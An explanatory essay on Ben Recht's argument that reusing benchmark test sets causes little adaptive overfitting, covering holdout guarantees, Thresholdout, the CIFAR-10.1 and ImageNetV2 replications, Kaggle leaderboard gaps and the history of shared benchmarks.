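# Ben Recht on benchmarks, holdout sets and test-set reuse in machine learning

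## What a test set is for, and why reusing it was thought to spoil it

Benjamin Recht is a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who writes the newsletter arg min. He thinks that scoring model after model on the same test data does very little harm, which is nearly the opposite of what statistics textbooks teach.

A machine learning model is a program that learns a rule from examples, such as photographs that people have labelled "dog" or "truck". A model can get every one of those examples right by memorising them, so its score on them is a poor guide to how it will handle a new photograph. Researchers therefore split their labelled examples into a training set, which the model learns from, and a test set, or holdout set, which they use only to score models. A benchmark is a combination of data, task and scoring rule that many groups share.

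*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook Recht wrote with the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, traces what may be the first such split to data that Bill Highleyman of Bell Labs mailed to Woody Bledsoe around 1960. The data came on a box of punch cards and consisted of 1,800 scanned letters and digits handwritten by 50 people. Bledsoe trained his character recogniser on 40 of the writers and tested it on the other ten, and it got about 60 percent of the characters wrong. Chao Kong Chow, the second researcher known to have used this test set, reused the same data and split and reduced the error to 41.7 percent.

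### The guarantee for models chosen in advance

The holdout method assumes that every example in the training and test sets is drawn independently from a single source. A model's true accuracy is the share of all examples from that source that it would get right. Nobody can observe this share directly, so we estimate it with the model's score on n test examples. The practical worry is how far off the estimate might be.

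For a model that someone picked without any sight of the test set, each test example behaves like the toss of a weighted coin. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, caps the chance that the score misses the true accuracy by more than ε at 2·exp(−2ε²n). With k such models, the chance that at least one of them misses is at most k times as large. Set 2k·exp(−2ε²n) equal to a tolerable failure probability δ, solve for ε, and the textbook guarantee drops out: with probability at least 1 − δ, every one of the k test scores lies within

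√( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

of the corresponding true accuracy.

With a test set of 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points for a single model and about 3.0 for a million models. It grows so little because it depends on k only through log k.

Even this is pessimistic, since the formula has to hold for models of any accuracy. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019), which Recht co-wrote, gives a more exact calculation for models that are right 75.6 percent of the time and a test set of 50,000 images. That test set could be used to evaluate 257,397 models, compared with about 550 under the formula above, with a 95 percent probability that all the measured accuracies would be within one percentage point of the true ones.

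### What changes when people look at the scores

The guarantee assumes that all k models were chosen before any of them was scored, but almost no one works that way. Suppose a model scores 81.2 percent, a small change raises the score to 81.5, and the researcher keeps the change. Some of the gain may be real, and some may reflect quirks of those particular 10,000 test examples. The next model inherits both. After a hundred rounds, the model may be closely tuned to the test set without ever having trained on it. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a widely used textbook, calls this adaptive overfitting and warns that, strictly speaking, data that has leaked to the modeller in this way can never again serve as a true test set.

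Hardt and Recht's textbook uses a counting argument to bound how much reuse can weaken the guarantee. On n test examples a score can take n + 1 different values, and the researcher might build a different next model for each. Over k rounds this makes a branching tree of up to (n + 1)^k models. The researcher builds only k of them, but which k depends on the test set, so a guarantee has to cover the whole tree. Replacing k with (n + 1)^k inside the formula's logarithm makes the margin grow roughly as √(k·ln(n + 1)/n). With 10,000 examples and a hundred models, the margin is about 21 points, compared with 2.0 for a hundred models chosen in advance.

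A very simple procedure can do almost as much damage as the counting argument allows. It generates k predictors that answer a yes-or-no question by coin flip, scores them all on the test set, discards those that got half or fewer right, and lets the rest vote. Each survivor has a tiny edge on the test set, by luck, and voting combines these edges. The true accuracy is still 50 percent, because every prediction is a coin flip, but the test score exceeds 50 percent by an amount proportional to √(k/n), where n is the number of test examples. With 1,000 predictors and 10,000 test examples, the score is about 57 percent.

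So the worst case can occur, up to the logarithmic factor. Once k approaches n, the theory gives no guarantee about the scores. The procedure is also worryingly similar to what practitioners do when they keep the models that scored well and average them.

This led to the traditional advice to use the test set only once, at the end. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* quotes another standard textbook, which says to keep it in a "vault" until then. Hardt and Recht agree that this is safe but say it is nothing like modern practice, in which researchers may use a popular test set tens of thousands of times. Hardt has since called benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

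The other obvious precaution is to collect a fresh test set for every round. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives the total number of labelled examples needed for T rounds as T·ln(2T/δ)/(2ε²), where ε is the error margin and δ the probability of exceeding it. A hundred rounds with a margin of two points would need just over a million examples, compared with about 10,400 if the hundred models had been fixed beforehand.

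### The reusable holdout

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, a group of theorists proposed leaving the researcher free and limiting what the test set reveals, which required neither a vault nor a million labels (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015). Hardt, one of the six authors, called attempts to restrict what data scientists do "ill-fated" in *The reusable holdout*, a post for Google's research blog (Hardt, 2015), so he and Recht largely agreed that the vault was impractical.

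Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated the danger with a small experiment in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by coin flip, so there was nothing to learn. Their imaginary analyst picked the attributes that correlated best with the label in the training set, kept those that correlated in the same direction in the holdout set, and combined them into a classifier. With 500 attributes selected, the classifier scored over 63 percent on the holdout set but 50 percent on fresh data. For 500 models fixed in advance, the guarantee would have limited the gap between holdout and true accuracy to 2.2 points, but here the gap was 13 points.

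Their remedy borrows from differential privacy. An algorithm that answers questions about a dataset is differentially private if changing any one record barely changes the probability of any possible answer. Its inventors wanted to protect the people in the records, but differential privacy also blocks adaptive overfitting, because an analyst cannot tailor a model to the quirks of the test examples if the answers they receive barely depend on any single example.

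The algorithm, Thresholdout, controls the researcher's access to the holdout set. When the researcher submits a model, Thresholdout compares the model's average score on the training set with its average score on the holdout set. If the two differ by less than a threshold with some random noise added, the researcher gets back the training score and learns only that the holdout score is close to it. If they differ by more, the researcher gets the holdout score with noise added, and the algorithm deducts one unit from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

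Most queries therefore reveal almost nothing about the holdout set. The number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of times the researcher overfits the training set grows no faster than about the square of that size. Simply adding noise to every score also cuts the worst-case error for k adaptive queries to n examples from √(k/n) to roughly k^(1/4)/√n, according to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019). Ignoring constants, 10,000 adaptive queries to 10,000 examples would leave an error of about ten percentage points, whereas without the noise there would be no guarantee at all.

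Thresholdout worked in the coin-flip experiment, and in a companion experiment with 20 weakly informative attributes it still let the analyst find a good classifier. But the scores it reported could be off by up to four points, because that was the threshold, and four points is a large gap between competing models on a mature benchmark. Dwork and colleagues also ran it with a looser setting than their proof requires, and with a different kind of noise.

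Hardt and Avrim Blum designed a variant for public leaderboards, the Ladder, which announces a new score only when a model beats the previous best by a set margin and otherwise repeats the old record. The number of submissions appears only inside a logarithm in its error bound, even when contestants adapt to earlier scores. However, the bound covers only the best score so far.

### A small case

None of these bounds can be used to predict how much inflation to expect when someone is just trying to build a good model. A small simulation with published code gives a rough idea. It uses 400 training examples and 100 test examples, with three input variables and a yes-or-no outcome. The author trained 24 versions of a standard method, gradient-boosted decision trees, with different settings and treated the best test score as the published record. Because the author had written the rule that generates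 the data, they could generate 10,000 fresh examples, enough to closely estimate the winner's true accuracy.

In one run, the record was 93 percent and the true figure was 91 percent. Over 600 repetitions, the record was higher than the true figure by an average of 1.5 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.2 to 1.7. It was too high in 73 percent of the runs and at least two points too high in 43 percent.

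If a model with 91 percent true accuracy is scored once on 100 examples, its score has a standard error of about 2.9 points. The inflation from picking the best of 24 is about half that. On 10,000 examples the standard error falls to 0.29 points, and if the inflation shrank in proportion, it would be around 0.15 points.

It is also smaller than one would naively expect. If 24 equally good models made unrelated mistakes, the top score would be about 5.6 points above that model's true accuracy. These 24 presumably got many of the same examples wrong, and some were really worse than others, so luck raised the top score less. The guarantee would have held even with an error of 18.5 points.

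However, the simulation is a mild test of reuse. The author tried a fixed list of settings and did not redesign anything after seeing a score, so all the inflation comes from picking the setting with the best score. People who keep adjusting their models in response to test scores over a long period could produce more inflation.

### Recht's objection

Recht thinks the word "overfitting" covers too much, and he separates three senses. Statistical overfitting is the sampling error of a finite test set, the 2.9 points above. Adaptive overfitting happens when people consult the test set so often that their model does worse on a new sample from the same source. Contextual overfitting is failure on data that differs in some way from the training data, as when a hospital replaces its X-ray machine. A larger test set reduces the statistical kind, and the vault and Thresholdout guard against the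 adaptive kind. None of these measures addresses the contextual kind, which is the one Recht worries about.

Recht (2025), in *Overfitting to theories of overfitting*, argues against the belief that a model with many adjustable parameters must predict badly, and tells readers to use a test set to choose among the models that fit their training data well. In another post, he lists lessons from his first machine learning class that popular textbooks still repeat, and calls the whole list "terrible advice". It includes the claims that a model that fits its training data perfectly will not work on new data, and that evaluating a holdout set too many times leads to overfitting.

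What Recht recommends instead has four steps:

1. Collect as large a dataset as possible.
2. Split it into a training set and a test set.
3. Find as many models as possible that interpolate the training set, meaning that they fit every training example exactly.
4. Of these, choose the one with the lowest error on the test set.

Recht calls the method "tried and true since 1962". He accepts that the law of large numbers may justify the last step, but says there is "still a lot of magic" in the third.

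The procedure barely conflicts with the theory if the researcher goes through it only once. Someone who trains a million models, scores them all once on 10,000 examples and takes the best is still covered by the guarantee, with a margin of error of 3.0 points. The first step matters because doing the same with 100 examples is much riskier. The conflict begins when the researcher returns from step four to step three after seeing the scores, as a whole field does when it works on one benchmark for a decade. The coin-flip vote proves that no general guarantee is available in that case, and Recht does not claim one. He claims that people who are seriously trying to build good models do not behave like the adversary in the proof. His evidence comes from image test sets that he and his colleagues rebuilt from scratch, and from the records of machine learning competitions.

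## New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

If years of reusing a test set had led to overfitting, models should score lower on new images of the same kind, and the newest models should drop the most because their developers had the most earlier scores to learn from. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) tested this on CIFAR-10, one of the most heavily used benchmarks in machine learning. The same four authors then added ImageNet and more models in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019).

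### Rebuilding the test sets

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as frog, ship and truck. The test set consists of 10,000 of these pictures. The dataset's creators selected them all from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures that other researchers had gathered by typing about 75,000 nouns into search engines. Many pictures remained under each noun, so Recht and colleagues could draw new ones from the same pool.

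Recht and his co-authors first traced every CIFAR-10 picture back to its search word. This mattered because the contents of a class can be unexpected. The most common search word in the airplane class, for example, is "stealth bomber". One author then took the role of the students who had labelled the original data, and picked about 9,000 candidates under the original instructions. A second author took the role of the supervising researchers and threw out anything unclear. From the rest they sampled 2,000 pictures with the same mix of search words as CIFAR-10, and removed near-duplicates of CIFAR-10 pictures. They ran no model on the new set, CIFAR-10.1, until it was finished.

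ImageNet asks a model to assign each photograph to one of 1,000 classes. The standard version has 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers never released. Most papers report accuracy on the validation images, so these serve as the test set in practice, though researchers also tune their models on them. The team therefore modelled its new test set on the validation set. They searched Flickr, the source of almost all the original validation images, for photographs from the year after ImageNet's 2012 release (two years for some classes). They sorted the results by upload date, because Flickr's relevance ranking might depend on a model trained on ImageNet. They collected 208,145 candidates and expected about a tenth to be good enough.

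To find the good ones, they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, as the ImageNet team had done. Each worker saw a grid of 48 pictures and ticked those that showed a given class, such as English foxhound. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who ticked it is its selection frequency. The grids also contained original validation images, so the same workers judged both the old and new pictures.

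The team then drew ten new images per class with the same spread of selection frequencies as the originals. If 40 percent of the original goldfish images had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish images came from that range. The team then looked through all 10,000 images themselves and replaced bad ones over 33 rounds. At one stage, about half the great white shark images showed museum models or statues. The final set is the main version of ImageNetV2.

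In the 2019 paper, Recht and his coauthors tested 34 models on CIFAR-10 and 67 on ImageNet, ranging from methods that predate deep learning to the best models of 2018.

### Three reasons a score can fall

Call the original test set S and its source D, and the new test set S′ and its source D′. The drop in a model's accuracy then splits into three parts:

acc(S) − acc(S′) = [acc(S) − acc(D)] + [acc(D) − acc(D′)] + [acc(D′) − acc(S′)]

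Recht and colleagues call the first bracket the adaptivity gap, the amount by which tuning to the old test set inflated the score. The second is the distribution gap, the effect of any difference between the two sources. The third is the generalization gap, the random sampling error in the new test set. The textbook guarantee covers this third gap because nobody had chosen a model by looking at S′. With 10,000 images, it comes to about one percentage point in either direction.

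The other two can't be separated for a single model, because nobody can observe acc(D), but they have different effects across many models. Suppose an old model scores 90 on the original test set and a new one scores 94, and half of the new model's lead comes from tuning to that test set. On fresh images of equal difficulty, the lead shrinks to two points. In a plot of new scores against old ones, the fitted line would have a slope below one, and in a bad case it would be flat. Harder images affect old and new models alike and need not change their order.

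### Lower scores, nearly the same order

Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by roughly 11 to 14 for the neural networks on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model of 2018 fell from 82.9 to 72.2 percent. Its top-5 score, which allows five guesses per image, fell from 96 to 90 percent, about the field's level in 2013.

But the models' ranking hardly changed. No model moved more than five places out of 67 on ImageNet, or more than four out of 34 on CIFAR-10.

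On the original CIFAR-10 test set, a standard network called ResNet-110 scored 93.5 percent and a more recent Shake-Shake network scored 97.1 percent, a lead of 3.6 points. On the new test set they scored 85.2 and 93.0 percent, so the lead grew to 7.8 points. If the Shake-Shake network's lead had come from quirks of the old test images, the lead should have shrunk.

The same thing happened across the board. The fitted line for CIFAR-10 is

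new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7,

and for ImageNet

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

The 95 percent confidence intervals for the slopes are 1.63 to 1.76 and 1.07 to 1.19. Each point gained on the old test set corresponded to a gain of more than one point on the new one. Adaptive overfitting would produce the opposite pattern.

It is tempting to conclude that newer models are also more robust, but the slopes are weaker evidence for that. Both networks in the example made a little over twice as many errors on the new images, and the better one lost fewer points largely because it had fewer errors to double. Recht and colleagues give a simple model of this. Each image has a difficulty and each classifier a skill s, and the chance of a right answer is Φ(s − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and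 variance σ², the classifier's accuracy is

Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ).

A harder test set changes μ and perhaps σ, but in the same way for every classifier. The classifiers' ranking therefore stays the same, and their old and new accuracies lie on a straight line after the inverse of Φ is applied to both. Recht and his coauthors offer this model as an illustration, not as the true explanation, but it fits their ImageNet results better than a straight line through the original percentages.

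The model also gives a fairer basis for comparison than a slope of one. A rise in average difficulty that takes ResNet-110 from 93.5% to 85.2% would take the Shake-Shake network from 97.1% to 92.3%, so harder images alone would have widened its lead to 7.1 points. Its actual lead was 7.8 points, which shows no sign of overfitting. The ImageNet result is slightly less clear. AlexNet, the network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The same calculation then predicts 73.7% for the best model, which scored 72.2%. Sampling error, a wider spread of difficulty in the new images, or a little adaptive overfitting could each explain part of that shortfall.

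The preserved order means little for models that were nearly tied. The top four on ImageNet originally scored between 82.5 and 82.9. On the new images they all scored 72.1 or 72.2, with a margin of error of about 0.9, and the model that had been fourth came first. A small gain on the old test set also doesn't predict the size of the gain on the new one. In the 2018 paper, adding a training trick called Cutout to one network raised its score by 0.12 points on the original CIFAR-10 test set and by about 1.5 on the new one.

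Overfitting from test-set reuse would not show up in the order or the slope if it had inflated every score by the same amount. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this and say that ruling it out would probably require images from the original data collection that someone had kept hidden for years.

Two checks suggest that the distribution gap is probably the main cause of the drops. In the first, Recht and his colleagues moved ImageNet's validation images into the training data, held out five other batches of 50,000 images in turn, and retrained a standard network each time. Its top-5 accuracy on these batches was between 92.55 and 92.62 percent, compared with 92.5 on the validation set and 84.7 on the new test set. If researchers had overfit to the validation images in particular, the network should have done worse on the other batches. Those batches were not wholly untouched, however, because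 researchers also tune models to fit the training images well. In the second check, retuning a CIFAR-10 network's settings recovered only half a percentage point of its drop.

### Are the new images harder?

Recht and colleagues think the new images are slightly harder, and they tested this by building two more versions of ImageNetV2 from the same Flickr candidates.

| Version | Rule for picking ten images per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
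|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency (the main version) | Same spread of frequencies as the original | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Threshold0.7 | Any with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| TopImages | The ten with the highest frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The choice of rule alone changed the average score by 14 points, about the same as the gap between the best and worst neural networks after AlexNet and its close equivalents. So the models are very sensitive to whatever makes workers hesitate over a picture. Yet the original validation images had an average selection frequency of 0.71, slightly below the 0.73 of the new test set's main version. By that measure the new images should have been no harder, but the models scored 12 points lower on them.

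*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced much of the accuracy drop to the matching step. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how often people in general would tick a picture. The paper uses the analogy of two piles of coins, one rigged to always land heads and one fair. If every coin is flipped ten times, a few fair coins will also land heads every time, and their record will match that of the rigged coins. Similarly, a Flickr picture's score of 0.75 is probably too high by chance, because most of the Flickr pool is poor, while an ImageNet picture with the same score comes from a pool already filtered for quality.

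In their simplest mathematical model, with n workers per image, the "matched" set is a mixture. A share n/(n + α + β) of it resembles ImageNet, and the rest resembles the unfiltered Flickr pool. The parameters α and β describe how selection frequencies are spread in that pool. With ten workers and their illustrative values of α = β = 2, 29 percent of the matched set would resemble the unfiltered pool.

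Engstrom and colleagues then showed each of the old and new images to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2 percent for the original images and 80.7 percent for the new ones. After they corrected for this difference, the accuracy drop shrank from 11.7 points to 3.6, give or take 1.5. This supports the "harder images" explanation but makes the drop look much less mysterious, since most of it came from how Recht's team had picked the images.

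The correction also lowers the slope for ImageNet from 1.13 in their calculation to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09, so the claim that each point gained on the original test set meant a gain of more than a point on new data no longer holds there. There is still no sign of the flattening that serious adaptive overfitting would cause. The remaining 3.6 points include the effects of both adaptive overfitting and any other differences between the two sets. Unless those differences happened to favour the new images, reuse inflated the average score by a few points at most.

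*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020), which Recht co-wrote, tested whether the new images are also harder for people, using five of its own authors as subjects. Three of them first spent months reviewing model predictions on about 40,000 images, so that any correct answer would count when a picture showed several things. All five then trained on the 1,000 classes and labelled 1,000 images from each test set in random order. None of their scores differed by more than one point between the old and new images. Under the same scoring, the models lost 5 to 8 points, including one that had trained on a billion Instagram pictures. Five people who helped to design the study are a small and unusual sample, but their scores show that a classifier can do equally well on both sets and that the remaining difficulty is specific to the models.

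Later work has questioned the practice of accepting only one label per image. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) tested 315 models, many of them newer, and found drops of 6 to 14 points. When they accepted any valid label, the drops ranged from 0 to 11 points, and 78 models lost less than a point. They conclude that the single-label rule largely explains the drop, because about 48 percent of the new images have several valid labels, compared with about 16 percent of the old. However, those two figures come from separate labelling projects with different procedures, and an earlier count on samples of 1,000 images put the shares at 34.4 and 30.0 percent. Shankar and colleagues still found a drop for every model when the same people labelled both sets, which makes their result more reliable, at least for models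 up to 2020.

Some of the "hard" images are mislabelled. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) examined the ImageNetV2 images that 66 classifiers all get wrong, and found that 67 percent had a wrong label according to an independent relabelling. So the 33 rounds of checking for ImageNetV2 missed many errors. But the corresponding figure for the original validation set is 61 percent, which suggests that both sets have this problem.

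### Newer models and other data

The 2019 scores are out of date, and many models have since passed 88 percent on ImageNet. According to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), accuracy on ImageNet's validation set is still the most widely reported number in visual recognition.

The ranking result still seems to hold too, though the recent evidence is limited. *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026) includes scores on both test sets for eight pretrained image models, including DINOv3, SigLIP 2 and CLIP. The scores range from 79.2 to 83.6 percent on the original and from 69.1 to 74.9 percent on ImageNetV2. The order is the same except for two adjacent models, half a point apart on the original, which swap places. The drops range from 8.6 to 10.1 points, and the better models again tend to lose less. The table covers only eight models and was made for another purpose, so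 it can't replace a repeat of the 2019 study, but these models were built with quite different training methods and fit the earlier pattern.

Other groups have tried the experiment on other data. Yadav and Bottou (2019) came closest to having the hidden test set that Recht and colleagues wished for. They reconstructed images from the original test set of MNIST, a classic collection of handwritten digits, that its makers had never released. Scores shifted slightly, and the ranking of models remained broadly reliable. Engstrom and colleagues count this among the replications that found little evidence of adaptive overfitting.

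Miller and colleagues (2020) extended this work from images to SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia passages. They found no adaptive overfitting on new Wikipedia passages, but scores fell when the passages came from newspapers, Reddit or Amazon reviews.

### What carries over to new data

Recht wrote in a 2023 blog post that he had been "frankly flabbergasted" by the results of the replications. He concluded that benchmarks have "absurdly robust internal validity", meaning that comparisons between models hold up on fresh data of the same kind. He does not extend this conclusion to external validity, which is whether results carry over to other data and uses, and he calls performance on new data "not predictable from benchmarking".

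The earlier simulation's author thinks this last claim goes too far. Outside academia, teams often build a test set to mirror the setting where they will use the model, and they keep refreshing it, moving older test examples into the training data. In the author's experience, such a test set predicts real performance very well as long as conditions change only modestly.

This is a fair objection to the wording, but it concerns a different kind of test set. Recht is talking about a fixed public benchmark and data from somewhere else, whereas the refreshed test set works because it keeps sampling the place where the model will be used. Even for public benchmarks, "not predictable" is too strong in one respect, because once a few models have scores on the new data, the straight-line fits give a good estimate of how the others will do there. But nobody could have known from the original ImageNet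 scores alone whether a new set of Flickr photographs would lower the models' scores by 12 points or raise them by two.

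## What competition records show, and why Recht thinks benchmarks work

The image replications could not fully separate adaptive overfitting from the effect of harder pictures. Records from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, come closer to separating the two because organisers usually split one pool of test examples into two parts at random. Contestants receive the whole test set without its labels and submit predictions for all of it. Kaggle shows the scores on one part on a public leaderboard during the competition. It keeps the scores on the other part private until the deadline and uses them to decide the winner.

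*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and five others, including Recht and Hardt, used this arrangement to measure adaptive overfitting. Contestants can tune their entries to the public examples but get no feedback from the private ones. If an entry scores 85 percent on the public examples and 82 percent on the private ones, the three-point gap estimates how much tuning inflated its public score, subject to sampling error in both sets. The study examined 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each, and 34 of those competitions used plain accuracy as the score.

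### Small gaps, with five exceptions

In the four accuracy competitions with the most submissions, entries that did better in public also did better in private, by almost the same amount. One of these was a speech recognition contest with 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public test examples. The worst-case theory offers no guarantee at all with so many entries and so few examples. Yet among the top tenth of entries, the private scores were if anything about a point higher than the public ones. (The submissions came from many teams, so no contestant saw all the feedback.)

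The most worrying of the four was a contest to predict insurance purchases, where the top tenth of entries had private scores about a point lower than their public ones. The test set had almost 200,000 examples, so the standard error of the gap is only about 0.24 points. Choosing the top tenth by public score favours lucky entries, but luck of that size explains only part of a one-point gap.

Roelofs and colleagues also ran a stricter test, with similar results. For each entry, they calculated how often a random split of the test set would produce a gap as large as the real one. In most of the four contests, improbably large gaps were more common than chance would predict. They were most common among the top tenth of entries and least common among each team's first entry, which is the pattern adaptive overfitting would produce. However, many contestants use the same software and make the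 same mistakes, so a single unlucky split can produce thousands of suspicious gaps. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that some competitions show mild overfitting, but that the effect is always small.

Across the 34 accuracy competitions, the average gap was mostly within two points in either direction. Five had larger gaps. The largest was in a robotics contest whose organisers confirmed that the public and private examples were not equivalent random samples. Another contest drew about 4,000 brain recordings from just seven people, so its test set was effectively very small. Of the other three, one had a public test set of 90 examples, and two had private test sets of 209 and 100. Based on this evidence, the paper suggests 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

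*train test split* (2025) suggests that published benchmarks probably overstate performance by much more than its small simulation with 24 models did, partly because researchers avoid publishing negative results. Kaggle is a useful check on this because its records include bad submissions as well as good ones, and the gaps are still small.

But Kaggle is a favourable setting. Contestants know that the private examples decide the prize, so they have good reason not to chase the public score too hard. An academic who sets a record on ImageNet faces no such final test. Most competitions also last months, whereas researchers have used ImageNet for well over a decade. And because both parts of the test set normally come from the same source, comparing them can't show how a model would do on data from another source. For the 86 competitions with other scoring rules, Kaggle released too little detail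 to calculate error bars, and the study left out contests to predict a quantity, such as a price.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Why did so much reuse do so little harm? Part of the answer may be that the models resemble one another. Mania and colleagues define the similarity of two models as the probability that both are right or both are wrong on the same example. If two models with error rates μ₁ and μ₂ made unrelated mistakes, their similarity would be

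μ₁μ₂ + (1 − μ₁)(1 − μ₂).

For 66 ImageNet models, this formula gives an average of 0.62 over all 2,145 pairs, but the measured average was 0.85. On 27.8 percent of the images, all 66 models were right, and on 4.7 percent, all of them were wrong.

The textbook guarantee adds up each model's chance of a misleading score as if these errors never overlapped. When two models agree on most examples, a test set that overstates one model's accuracy will usually overstate the other's too, so the sum counts much of the same risk twice. Correcting for this roughly quadruples the number of models that ImageNet's validation set can safely evaluate, to about a million.

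A stronger assumption raises the figure to 100 million. Under this assumption, some images are so easy that every model gets them right, and the models err independently on the rest. Mania and colleagues admit that this isn't exactly true of ImageNet models, but they expect the real pattern to be even more favourable.

These figures still apply only to models chosen in advance. When a researcher chooses each model in response to earlier scores, the number of possible models exceeds even the larger allowance by the third round. Similarity helps here only if most of those possible models are nearly the same. Mania and colleagues prove a better guarantee under that condition, but they don't show that human researchers meet it. Their most relevant evidence comes from an automated search that chose network designs for CIFAR-10 in response to earlier scores. Twenty designs picked at random from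 that search had an average similarity of 97.5 percent, compared with about 94 percent for equally accurate models whose mistakes are unrelated.

### An expert who slept through the contest

Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, deal with adaptivity more directly. They imagine a referee who fell asleep when the test set was created, knowing all the science of the time, and has just woken up. They ask how long a message the referee would need to reproduce a published model.

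Suppose the message takes b bits. There are only 2^b such messages, so the model belongs to a list of at most 2^b models. Because the referee knows nothing about the test set, this list was fixed before anyone scored a model. The guarantee for models chosen in advance therefore covers the whole list, no matter how many scores the researchers looked at while choosing the message. Since the logarithm of 2^b is proportional to b, the inflation is at most a small constant times √(b/n), where n is the number of test examples.

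The message only has to describe the training recipe, because training starts from random values and the recipe has to work for most random starts. If the message also had to include the millions of adjustable numbers in a large network, the bound would be useless. Momentum is older than ImageNet, so "Train with momentum 0.9" is enough to describe it. Batch normalization came after ImageNet and may have caught on because it raised scores on popular test sets, so the message has to explain it in full.

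Arora and Zhang estimate that ResNet-152, a well-known image network, takes between 426 and 1,032 bits to describe, depending on how they count. Its top-5 error on ImageNet's validation images is 4.49 percent, and the bound limits its true error to 7.39 percent under the shortest count and 9.49 percent under the longest. So reuse inflated this model's score by at most 2.9 to 5.0 points, at a confidence level of 95 percent. Top-5 accuracy rose by about 17 points between AlexNet and the best models of 2019, and overfitting could not account for most of that gain. But the bound is far too loose to rank models with similar scores, such as ResNet-152 and DenseNet-264, the other network they analysed, which was only 0.8 points behind.

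The count also depends on judgement. The 426-bit version assumes that the referee already knows AlexNet, because its developers seem to have designed it on an earlier year's data. Someone also has to decide which later techniques became popular because of the test set. I still find this explanation the more convincing of the two, because it covers researchers who react to every score they see. But it works only for models that others can rebuild from public data and a short recipe.

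### From speech recognition to protein folding

Both explanations rely on a community that shares data and copies methods, and the US government did much to create one. Shared data had already proved useful in the 1960s. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes a method that had a reported accuracy of 78.4 percent on handwritten characters but reached only 19.6 percent when Highleyman and a colleague tried it on their own dataset. But sharing stayed informal, and by the 1970s funders had lost patience with the field's unkept promises.

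In 1986, Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the US defence research agency DARPA, found a way to restore the funding. His speech-recognition programme gave every group the same task and data, and a neutral body, now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology, scored the results. The programme produced TIMIT, a set of 6,300 recorded sentences from 630 speakers, divided into training and test data. Narayanan (2024) recounts in *Pre-read* that the linguist Mark Liberman called the approach the common task framework. Ustyuzhanin and Carlens (2024) list its components as public training data, competitors with a common task, and a referee who scores their entries on hidden test data.

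Researchers disliked the testing at first, and one compared it to being back in first grade. *Datasets*, a textbook chapter by Hardt, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, quotes the computational linguist Kenneth Church, who recalled that people who had objected to two tests a year later began to test themselves every hour. Church also called the programme "glamour-and-deceit-proof", because funders could check progress without trusting anyone's account of it.

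Companies later took up the format. In 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars to anyone who could improve its film recommendations by 10 percent, and over nearly three years 5,169 teams made 44,014 submissions. The contest established the value of matrix factorization, which predicts a rating from a few hidden traits of the viewer and the film. Researchers had proposed using it to recommend films as early as 1998, but nobody had shown so clearly before that it beat the alternatives.

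The annual ImageNet competition began in 2010, and AlexNet won by a wide margin in 2012. In *Benchmarking Culture* (2026), Recht credits that competition with the field's switch to neural networks, though he jokes about how "monocausal" this sounds. His other example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Its success in a competition led people to declare protein folding solved. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry was awarded partly for work on protein structure prediction.

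### Frictionless reproducibility

The Stanford statistician David Donoho gives this way of working much of the credit for recent progress in AI. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), he argues that some fields have reached "frictionless reproducibility", in which researchers can build on one another's work almost immediately. This requires shared data, shared code and competitive challenges. A newcomer can download the code that holds the current record, run it, change one thing and see whether the score rises. Donoho thinks people have mistaken the resulting speed of progress for the arrival of a new kind of intelligence.

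Recht published a reply in 2024, "The Mechanics of Frictionless Reproducibility", which he later described as a "concurrence and analysis of the mechanism and costs". In *Benchmarking Culture*, he starts from the problem that no formal proof can show that a model will work on new examples, so researchers have to persuade each other by demonstration. In a successful paper, researchers claim that a particular method can predict some outcome from some data, and shared data and code let rivals check the claim and try to beat it. Recht thinks this rivalry is a large part of why benchmarks work, and he praises the field for being honest about it.

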